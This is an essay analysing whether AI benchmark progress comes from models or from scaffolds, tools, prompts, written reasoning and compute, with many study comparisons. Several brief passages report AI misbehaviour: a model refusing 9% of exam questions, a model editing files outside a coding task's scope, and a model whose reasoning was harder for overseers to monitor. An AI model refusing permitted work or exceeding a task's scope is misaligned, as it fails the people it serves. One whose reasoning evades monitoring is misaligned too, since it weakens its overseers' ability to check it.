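Opus 4.1's score in CORE-Agent fell from 51.1% to 42.2% with more reasoning, a drop of four tasks. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered its score by the same amount, so that drop could easily be due to chance or settings. The 16-task gain for Opus 4.5 is much harder to explain that way.

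The marking was also faulty. Carlini noticed that the automatic marker rejected some correct answers, partly because it allowed too little numerical variation when a paper's results were identical on every run. The HAL team checked the responses of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code by hand, accepted its answers on eight affected tasks and removed one task whose dataset had disappeared from the web, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. The revised score doesn't belong in the table above, because the scores there come from the automatic marker. But those scores may not be entirely fair. The team found that many of the marking errors had gone unnoticed until an agent was good enough to solve the tasks in an unexpected way, so the errors probably lowered the best system's score more than the others'.

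Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, and built a corrected version with 39 tasks. On it, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, which shrank the gap between the scaffolds from 16 tasks to 3. Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent. Going from Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code therefore gains 4 tasks. Averaging over the two orders in which the model and scaffold can be changed credits all 4 to the model and none to the scaffold.

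The scaffold still mattered a great deal for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in CORE-Agent, so it is evidently not a bad scaffold in general. These comparisons are imperfect, though, because the Claude models ran with reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent.

The original CORE-Bench scores are probably the most striking published case of a scaffold nearly doubling a model's score on realistic work. Scores on the corrected tasks suggest that a good part of the effect for Opus 4.5 depended on flaws in the benchmark or details of the setup.

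### From gains to shares of variance

A larger grid has no single old system and new system, so researchers usually divide the variance instead. They square every model effect and add up the squares over the whole grid, then do the same for the scaffold effects, the interactions and the noise. If every model-scaffold pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to the total variation in the scores, and researchers can report each as a share of that total.

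A factor's share of the variance can differ from its share of the gain, even when both come from the same scores, because variance is calculated from squared effects, which gives the larger effect a greater share. In the grid of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model accounts for 37% of the gain but 25% of the variance, and the scaffold for 63% of the gain but 74% of the variance. The interaction accounts for the other 2% of the variance, and the variance shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

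Studies that divide the credit in one way or another have come to very different conclusions.

*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) uses a statistical method to separate the effects of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. It finds that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from the software benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

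These figures support the view that scaffolds matter about as much as models for someone choosing a system today. Guo and colleagues also found large gaps between scaffolds on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, but they reject the idea that the scaffold alone explains the results, since agents still need a model that can plan, write code and debug it.

Some of the scaffold effect on Terminal-Bench may come from speed, because a slow scaffold can run out of time on tasks it could otherwise solve. In *Benchmarks as Software*, moving OpenAI models from Codex to the Terminus-2 scaffold lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of the benchmark, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

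Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in benchmark scores than models did. They used HAL's results for 18 models on eight benchmarks and converted each score *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which going from 94% to 95% counts for about five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. A regression using only the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about 52% of the variation in the converted scores. Adding the scaffold to the regression improved the fit more than adding the model did.

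They also found that a better scaffold could sometimes reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the best cases changing the scaffold cut costs as much as about two years of falling prices would.

Their data don't cover every combination of model and scaffold. HAL typically ran a model in its Generalist Agent and in one scaffold made for the benchmark, and most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. A weak general scaffold would make scaffolds look more important, and Gundlach and colleagues stress that their results depend on using the Generalist Agent as the baseline. They also caution that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely. Controlling for cost could also understate the models' contribution, because stronger models usually cost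 more and the regression may attribute part of their advantage to price.

### Fully crossed studies

Dan and colleagues, who built SWE-Bench Pro V2, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 of its tasks. In their figures, the scaffold appears to matter much less than the model. The task explains 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation from run to run.

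But this division also makes the model look unimportant, because it is based on the variance in single successes and failures. Some of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty and between repeated attempts, which have little to do with the choice between models and scaffolds. If we leave both out, the model accounts for 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

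*MedicalHarness* tested five models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks, from calculating risk scores to resolving insurance denials in a browser. Wang and colleagues ran each task three times for every model-scaffold pair. They averaged the scores over tasks before dividing the variance, which removed the effect of differences in task difficulty. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for another 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. Excluding run-to-run variation, the model's share is 71%.

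So a study that gives the model 2.7% and one that gives it 58% agree fairly well once they use a similar total.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from the same kind of grid. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each model-scaffold pair twice. The table below presents the three crossed studies in roughly comparable terms, leaving out the variation between tasks and runs where the studies reported it separately.

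| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Two strong, one weaker | Three general programming scaffolds | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five, from 26 to 120 billion weights | Five released products | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three with similar scores | Three, from stripped-down to full | 3% | 88% | 9% |

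### Why the studies disagree

The shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers put into the grid. In Dan and colleagues' study, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in every scaffold, while Inkling, a weaker model, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Without Inkling, the share credited to the model falls from 80% to about a third, though the remaining differences are so small that many could be due to chance.

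Wang and colleagues found the same thing on their memory tasks, where the agent has to find a fact in a long patient history. The model mattered more than the scaffold across all five models, but the scaffold mattered more when they compared only the three models in their main results.

The division of credit also depends on the task. On those memory tasks, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variance for all five models. On tasks that required working through large amounts of clinical data, success was so rare that 40% of the variance was between runs of the same model-scaffold pair.

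A scaffold can also lower a score without making the model worse at finding answers. On the calculation and memory tasks, Wang and colleagues measured how often each system gave an answer and how well it scored on the questions that every scaffold had answered. In nine of ten combinations of model and task type, the scaffolds differed more in how often they answered than in their scores on these shared questions. Answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the shared questions usually differed by 2 to 6. A study that includes one scaffold that often runs out of time will therefore find a large scaffold effect.

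An interaction can also depend on a single pair of model and scaffold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex, but Qwen3.6 did about equally well in both, at 47% and 42%. Whether Codex looks like a bad scaffold for browser work therefore depends on which of these models a study includes.

Scaffolds that barely affect accuracy may still affect how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in a scaffold called Pi, while its accuracy differed by 1.5 points. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. A model's success rate varied by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. So researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter partly because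 some measure success and others measure token use.

### Why these shares do not measure progress over years

Even a perfect grid of current systems can't show how much models have contributed to progress since 2023. In an example with invented scores, three models from 2026 and one from 2023 run in the same three scaffolds.

| Model | Plain scaffold | Medium scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
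| A (2026) | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| B (2026) | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| C (2026) | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| D (2023) | 10% | 15% | 20% |

With only the three models from 2026 included, the model averages are 59%, 60% and 61%, and the scaffold averages are 55%, 60% and 65%. The scaffold accounts for 96% of the variance and the model for 4%. A headline writer could fairly say that scaffolds explain nearly all the differences between current agents.

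Moving from the old model in the plain scaffold to model C in the full one raises the score from 10% to 66%, a gain of 56 points. Changing the model adds 46 points in any of the three scaffolds, and changing the scaffold adds 10 for any model. There is no interaction, so the order of the changes doesn't matter, and the model gets 82% of the credit. If we include model D in the variance calculation, the scaffold's share drops from 96% to about 4%, although no scaffold has become better or worse.

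The scaffold's share was high at first because the three models were nearly equal, as models from the same period often are. Comparing them only with each other hides the improvement they all share. Similarly, a study of adult brothers might find that diet explains more of the variation in their height than age does, even though they all grew a lot between the ages of 3 and 20.

The table could also understate how much scaffolds have contributed, because it includes only current ones. This would happen if the scaffolds of 2023 were much worse than today's plain loop. To measure progress, the grid needs old and new versions of both models and scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have improved. The Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard span only six months, and the two scaffolds used with them are not an older and a newer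 one.

### Testing the position paper

Zhang and colleagues make the most explicit argument that the scaffold matters more than the model. In their "Binding Constraint Thesis", they argue that for long tasks and leading models of comparable ability, the scaffold is often at least as important as the model and may matter much more.

They test it by comparing two averages. Harness variance is how much a model's score varies across scaffolds, averaged over models. Model variance is how much scores within a scaffold vary across models, averaged over scaffolds. In their grid, harness variance was 18.48 and model variance was 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

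| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The scaffold effect looks real. Every model improved at both steps, and each scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one. But the ratio of 7.8 is weak evidence of how much models matter in general. Zhang and colleagues picked these three because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close, which made a small difference between models likely.

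Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose different scaffolds. The minimal one had no context compression, retries after errors or checks on the work, while the full one had all of these and could also return to an earlier state. The minimal scaffold may have been unusually poor. GPT-5.4 scored 55% with it, although the older GPT-5 had scored 65% on the whole benchmark in SWE-bench's own tests with mini-SWE-agent. The 100 tasks may have been harder than average, but the researchers also stopped each run after 50 steps, whereas mini-SWE-agent normally allows 250.

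Some of their evidence from public leaderboards has the same problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from moving to Claude Code. But picking the top six from a leaderboard almost guarantees a narrow spread. They also argue that on 50 SWE-bench tasks in HAL, the gaps between scaffolds are much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. The gap for Sonnet 4.5, for example, was 34 points. But on the same tasks in SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3 scored 24% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 68%, a spread of 44 points.

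Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal, they exclude cases where one model is far more capable than the others, and they admit that the result depends on which scaffolds a study samples. They also say that a crossed experiment on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, would refute their claim if model variance exceeded scaffold variance.

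That test is less demanding than it sounds, because the thesis comes with no measure of comparable ability that is independent of scores. Wang and colleagues found larger model variance in all four kinds of medical work, and Dan and colleagues' scores give the same result for programming. A defender of the thesis could answer that the models in those studies were too unequal to be comparable. But if models count as comparable only when their scores are close, model variance will be small by definition and the thesis will be hard to refute.

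They also give a theoretical reason for expecting scaffolds to dominate. A model receives only the information the scaffold gives it, so they argue that recovering from an error is a property of the scaffold and doesn't improve with a better model. This goes too far, because in METR's code-repair task a later Claude model recovered from its own mistakes and GPT-4 Turbo did not, although both ran in the same loop. The scaffold has to return the error message, but recovering from the error also depends a lot on the model.

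Zhang and colleagues' recommendation holds despite all these objections. They want anyone who publishes an agent's score to describe the scaffold and either keep it the same for every model or vary it deliberately. When models have similar scores, the scaffold can determine which one comes out ahead. GPT-5.4 led in their minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, though three of the reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one run out of 200.

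Critics find much less support in the thesis for the claim that scaffolds account for most of the progress of recent years. Zhang and colleagues write that current evaluations "systematically misattribute harness-level gains to model improvements". That is a claim about gains, but their grid contains only models from the same period. On SWE-bench Verified, the full scaffold adds 8.5 to 13 points, which is useful to someone choosing a system today, but going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in one unchanged scaffold of about 100 lines added 43 points.

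## Testing the model without tools, special prompts or written reasoning

Testers can also remove the scaffold by using questions that need only one call to the model and no tools. They can then cut the prompt to little more than the question, and finally stop the model from writing out its reasoning. If newer models still do better than older ones after one of these aids is removed, that aid can't explain all of their progress.

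### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the best-known test of this kind. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and about four fifths require an exact answer rather than a multiple-choice selection. In one, the model must say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

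Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two setups for such questions. In one, the model can only reason from what it learned in training. In the other, it can also search the web, open pages and run programs. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model seems to have copied it from one of them.

The table below compares the two setups for five models.

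| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |

These are the developers' own figures. The Mythos Preview scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that restates Anthropic's results, and the DeepSeek scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The other two rows combine scores from different collections. The lower figures come from the *Humanity's Last Exam* page on There's AI For That, which doesn't specify whether the models had tools. The higher figures come from AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* and LLM Reference, which label them as runs with tools.

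Tools clearly help, but scores have risen more without them. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that OpenAI's o1 came first when the exam launched in January 2025, with 8.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, without tools according to Google, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools that April. With tools, Mythos Preview scored 64.7%. Tools therefore added 7.9 points to its score, while the gain from o1 to Mythos Preview without tools was 48.5 points.

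That calculation changes the model first, and changing the tools first would require o1's score with the 2026 tools. The starting point is also too low. Epoch AI explains that the organisers tested each question on leading models and kept only the questions they got wrong. Those models were therefore bound to score badly, and a different model of the same ability would probably have done better because it would have made different mistakes.

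A fairer starting point is o3-mini, which came out just after the exam and so wasn't used to choose the questions. It scored 13.37% on the text-only questions at its high reasoning setting, according to an encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam* that gives results from Scale AI, one of the exam's two creators. Those questions are only part of the exam, but starting at 13% instead of 8% would still leave a rise of more than 40 points.

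### Which published scores allowed tools

Many lists mix scores obtained with and without tools. The website There's An AI For That puts Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and describes the run only as using chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning. Kimi K2.5, its predecessor, scored 24.37% in Scale AI's tests, according to a later version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, reached 56.0% with tools, so the 54.0% is much more likely to be a score with tools too.

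The same list gives 44.4% for both Grok 4 Heavy, from July 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. xAI's figure for Grok 4 Heavy came from several agents working together with a code interpreter and web access, while Gemini's came from a model on its own. The equal scores are therefore evidence of progress over those seven months, since the newer model matched the older system without a scaffold.

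Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that Scale AI's official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and criticizes other lists for often mixing scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part.

Two testers can get very different scores for the same model, even without tools. Scale AI measured 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.7 points below the 46.9% in the table above. That gap is larger than the model's gain from tools. The testers probably used different reasoning settings, so a series of scores should come from one tester where possible. Scale AI's highest score on 1 May 2026 was 46.44%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still far above any score at the launch.

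### The recent plateau on the exam

Scores with tools barely changed in the middle of 2026. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in April, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5. It lists 57.2% for Astra, slightly below the 58.7% scored in March by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses extra computation on each question. On this exam alone, both companies' models could appear to have stalled for five months.

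The more likely explanation is that the exam was running out of questions that a better model could get right. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The same models also kept improving on other tests over those months. Scores had not quite reached a ceiling, since Moonshot later claimed 70.0% with tools for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

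Refusals also lower some scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, apparently without tools, but it refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, which would put it slightly above Mythos Preview rather than below it.

In September 2026 the exam's creators published HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its legacy tests. The best score on the new set is already about 80%. But the change of questions alone may have raised scores, so the new results can't extend the old series.

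### Why tools matter more for charts than for mathematics

How much a model loses without tools depends heavily on the task. ArXivMath takes problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of little more than one problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 65.99% without tools, so the gap between the two models was about ten times as large as Mythos 5.1's gain from tools. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the abstracts were in Mythos 5.1's training data, which would exaggerate its lead.

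Chartography, a test of reading values from specialised charts, gives nearly the opposite result. Anthropic ran three models with and without tools for cropping the image and running code.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

The tools added between 43.6 and 53.4 points to each model's score. The gap between the best and worst models was 13 points without tools and 3.2 points with them. This is what we would expect if the scaffold claim were true, although all three models came out within a few months of each other.

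The reason may be that written reasoning can't easily make up for a detail the model has failed to see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text or symbols. Cropping gives the model a closer look at the relevant part of the chart.

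### What elaborate prompts still add

Good answers once depended heavily on the prompt. In 2023 Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft developed Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions. For each question, it found similar ones and put them in the prompt as examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked the question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and took the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored about 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ahead of models other groups had trained specially for medicine.

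A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave similar questions to o1-preview in *From Medprompt to o1*. With a plain prompt, the new model scored around 95%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which had helped GPT-4, tended to make o1-preview perform worse. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to write out its reasoning unprompted, so the improvement no longer required a carefully built prompt and repeated runs. Because o1-preview wrote a great deal of reasoning before each answer, the result doesn't show that its whole advantage came from better medical knowledge.

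Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest such aid, an instruction to think step by step, in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked models difficult science questions 25 times each, with and without the instruction. It raised the average scores of several older models, by up to about 14 points. Among models already trained to reason, scores rose by about three points for two of OpenAI's and fell by about three for one of Google's, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. The older models gained less than might be expected from the instruction's reputation, probably because many of them already wrote out some steps without being told to.

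Instructions can still change a score in 2026 when the marking depends on something the model cannot infer. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fails a solution if it changes any file outside the scope of the task, even when the change is useful. At higher effort settings, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes added comments or edited a nearby documentation page, and its score fell. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but reported scores obtained without it. OpenAI ran Astra with a prompt telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files.

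Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. The prompts could account for some or all of that 2.4-point difference. But the instructions work by describing what the marker wants, much as ARC Prize did when it told models that they could carry notes forward. Unlike Medprompt, they don't supply a method for solving the problem.

Removing elaborate prompts would lower GPT-4's scores more than a recent model's. Comparing the two with only the bare question therefore exaggerates how much models have improved since 2023, at least for anyone who would have used a good prompt with GPT-4. On the medical questions, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 was about 5 points when GPT-4 was run with Medprompt and more than twice that when it was given a plain prompt.

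### Answering without written reasoning

Reasoning tokens count as part of the model, but testing without them is still useful because it shows what the model can work out before it writes anything. Written reasoning can make a large difference. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on Humanity's Last Exam at its low reasoning setting and 55.4% at its second-highest. That 12.4-point gain, apparently with tools available both times, is larger than the 7.8 points the model gained from tools.

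Suppose the question is 17 × 24 + 58. A model that can write out its reasoning can first write 408, then add 58 to get 466. If it has to answer at once, its first token is already part of the answer, so it has to do all of the arithmetic in one pass through the network.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave models competition-style math problems and made them answer immediately. He expressed the results as time horizons, as METR does. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it was expected to solve half of the problems that take a person that long. Horizons had doubled roughly every nine months. However, a language model estimated the human times.

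If those estimates were all too long by the same factor, the horizon would be too long by that factor but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the problem would distort the doubling time as well. If the estimated time rose as the 1.2th power of the true time, for example, every true doubling would look like 1.2 doublings, and a real doubling time of about eleven months would appear to be nine.

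*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extends Greenblatt's work to many more subjects. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) The post summarises *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper that the three wrote with Greenblatt and others. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and other subjects. Special prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

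They estimated the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks included these times, and the researchers ran small trials to measure them for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. For the second measure, o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, attempted each question eight times, and the researchers counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. They dropped any question it never solved.

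| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The second range is narrower partly because the calculation treats the token counts as exact, although they come from only eight attempts. The first range, which runs from a doubling time of under six months to one of nearly two years, probably better reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Using only the questions with measured human times gives a similar estimate, 349 days, but the upper end of the range rises to more than five years.

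Greenblatt's doubling time of nine months, or about 270 days, fits reasonably well with the 246 to 387 days that Ward and colleagues found in individual subjects. The close match between 3.5 minutes and 3 minutes is weaker support, because both studies used language models to estimate many of the human times and could share the same errors.

Another weakness is that the fitted curves are poorly supported for long questions, because only one benchmark in the main analysis has questions that take people more than half an hour. Including longer tasks, some with several turns of tool use, changed the trend little. But written reasoning is harder to rule out in these tasks, because a model can put some of it in the comments or unused lines of a program.

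The estimates could also be too low. A model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately, so better prompts or practice might reveal more ability. The benchmarks also include some factual recall, so part of the growth must come from models recalling more facts.

OpenAI observed something similar in Astra, which came out too late to be included in the study. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra could solve problems with fewer written steps.

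### How much of the progress came from written reasoning

METR's time horizons, measured on models that can reason in writing and use a scaffold, have grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues say this is because "most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from externalized reasoning". Their numbers roughly support this, depending on which METR trend we use.

GPT-5.5 came out a little over three years after GPT-4. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon without written reasoning doubled about three times in that period, making it roughly eight times as long. Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's trend, which gives a little over six doublings. By that comparison, about half of the doublings remain when models can't write out their reasoning. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which gives nearly nine doublings, of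 which only about a third remain.

This comparison can't show exactly how much of the extra growth comes from written reasoning. METR's tasks are mostly software work and the others are mostly short questions, so the two trends would differ somewhat even if reasoning made no difference. METR's systems also have tools and can respond to what happens when they run a command, so some of the extra growth may come from training on agent work or from better use of the tools. A cleaner experiment would run the same models on the same questions with and without written reasoning.

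An eightfold rise in three years is hard to reconcile with the plateau claim, even if the true figure is much lower. The models also had no tools or long record of earlier steps, so a scaffold could hardly have produced the rise.

There is some indirect support for the pretraining claim. Testing immediate answers is about as close as a test of finished models comes to measuring the network itself, and these answers have improved more slowly than answers with written reasoning. But they have improved, and training after pretraining can improve them too. The estimates are also too uncertain to show whether improvement slowed after 2024, when the reports of disappointing pretraining runs appeared.

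Written reasoning is a learned skill, so it isn't simply one more aid. A defender of the scaffold claim might still count it as one, and could then attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to aids. But telling GPT-4 to think step by step only helped it somewhat, and didn't enable it to solve what o1-preview solved with a plain prompt. Developers trained that ability into o1-preview's weights, largely with reinforcement learning. The defender's better point is that writing out all those steps takes more computation.

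### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

It is still unclear whether that training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it more likely to find solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

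1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose the model has this success rate on two problems, and training raises the rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first.

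Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and sometimes reduced the range of problems they could solve. With so many attempts at a short numerical answer, a model could be right by luck. The researchers read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, which partly addresses this concern.

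Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual in such experiments, on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the base model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Both results can be true, because a short period of training on familiar mathematics may only bring out abilities the model already has, while longer training on unfamiliar puzzles adds new ones.

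Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out existing ones matters less for the plateau claim than for predicting future progress. A user who wants a bug fixed usually can't recognise the one good repair among 256, so raising the success rate from 2% to 90% is a real improvement in the finished model. But if reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining put there, its gains will run out as success rates approach 100% on the problems the base model could sometimes solve, and developers will need better base models to go further. Both papers studied models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers don't publish the base models needed for such a test.

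## Allowing for the computation spent on each task

A new model can outscore its predecessor because it is better or because it uses more run-time compute on each task, for example by writing more reasoning tokens before it answers. A scaffold can also add compute by allowing more turns, running the whole task several times or taking a vote among the results. When we compare two models in the same scaffold, we can therefore mistake the effect of extra compute for a better model. The same mistake is possible when we compare scaffolds using a single model.

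*GVS5H* (2026) tests a programming scaffold that replaces a single call to the model with a plan, a brainstorm, up to ten rounds of work and a final pass. Every model in the study scored higher with the scaffold than with one call, but output tokens roughly tripled. The planning may have helped, or three plain attempts might have done just as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the elaborate system with direct calls plus retries, and reporting accuracy and cost together, which could show whether the planning helped.

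Higher spending can also be a result of success. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), four scaffold variants for ARC-AGI-3 rank in the same order by average score and by average cost, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. But an agent that reaches a new level also keeps playing and adding to its cost after a weaker one has stopped.

### Comparing curves instead of single scores

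A fairer comparison runs each model at several budgets. In this example, with invented numbers, both models gain 10 points whenever spending rises tenfold.

| Spending per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30% | 45% |
| $1 | 40% | 55% |
| $10 | 50% | 65% |

The new model leads the old one by 15 points at any equal budget. A leaderboard that lists the old model at $0.10 and the new one at $10 shows a gain of 35 points, because spending a hundred times as much adds 20 points to either model's score.

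If we plot these scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, each model's results form a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force can produce similar lines, so the line for OpenAI's o1 doesn't show how much better its reasoning was than brute force. The distance between two models' lines is more informative than the rise in either one.

*Sketch-and-Verify* (2026) reports results on 19 programming problems that Google's cheap Gemini Lite model had failed. A hundred plain samples from Lite solved 53% of them, and a more structured method with the same number of candidates solved 79%, so the design of the method mattered. But a single attempt by the stronger Gemini Flash solved 89%, for about $0.00011 per problem. A hundred Lite attempts, at roughly $0.00002 each, would cost about 18 times as much. Choosing problems that Lite had failed favours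 Flash, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set.

Comparing systems at equal cost can also favour the scaffold. In *GVS5H*, the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna with the planning scaffold did as well as a single call to GPT-5.6-Terra for less than half the price.

Comparisons also depend on whether computation is measured in tokens or dollars. Agents resend their history at every turn, and providers charge much less for input they have already processed. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), this cached input made up 90% of the tokens at low reasoning effort but 27% of the bill, while output was under 4% of the tokens and more than half of the bill. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per correct answer. In Starace's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44 for each correct answer to the easier questions, while Opus 4.7 cost $0.24 in the same scaffold. Sonnet's tokens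 were cheaper, but it used more of them and got fewer answers right.

### Eight attempts on APEX-Agents

The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, assumes that attempts are independent. With a success rate of 24% and eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.76<sup>8</sup>, or about 89%. A scaffold that could pick out a successful attempt would seem to turn a poor model into a good one just by running it eight times.

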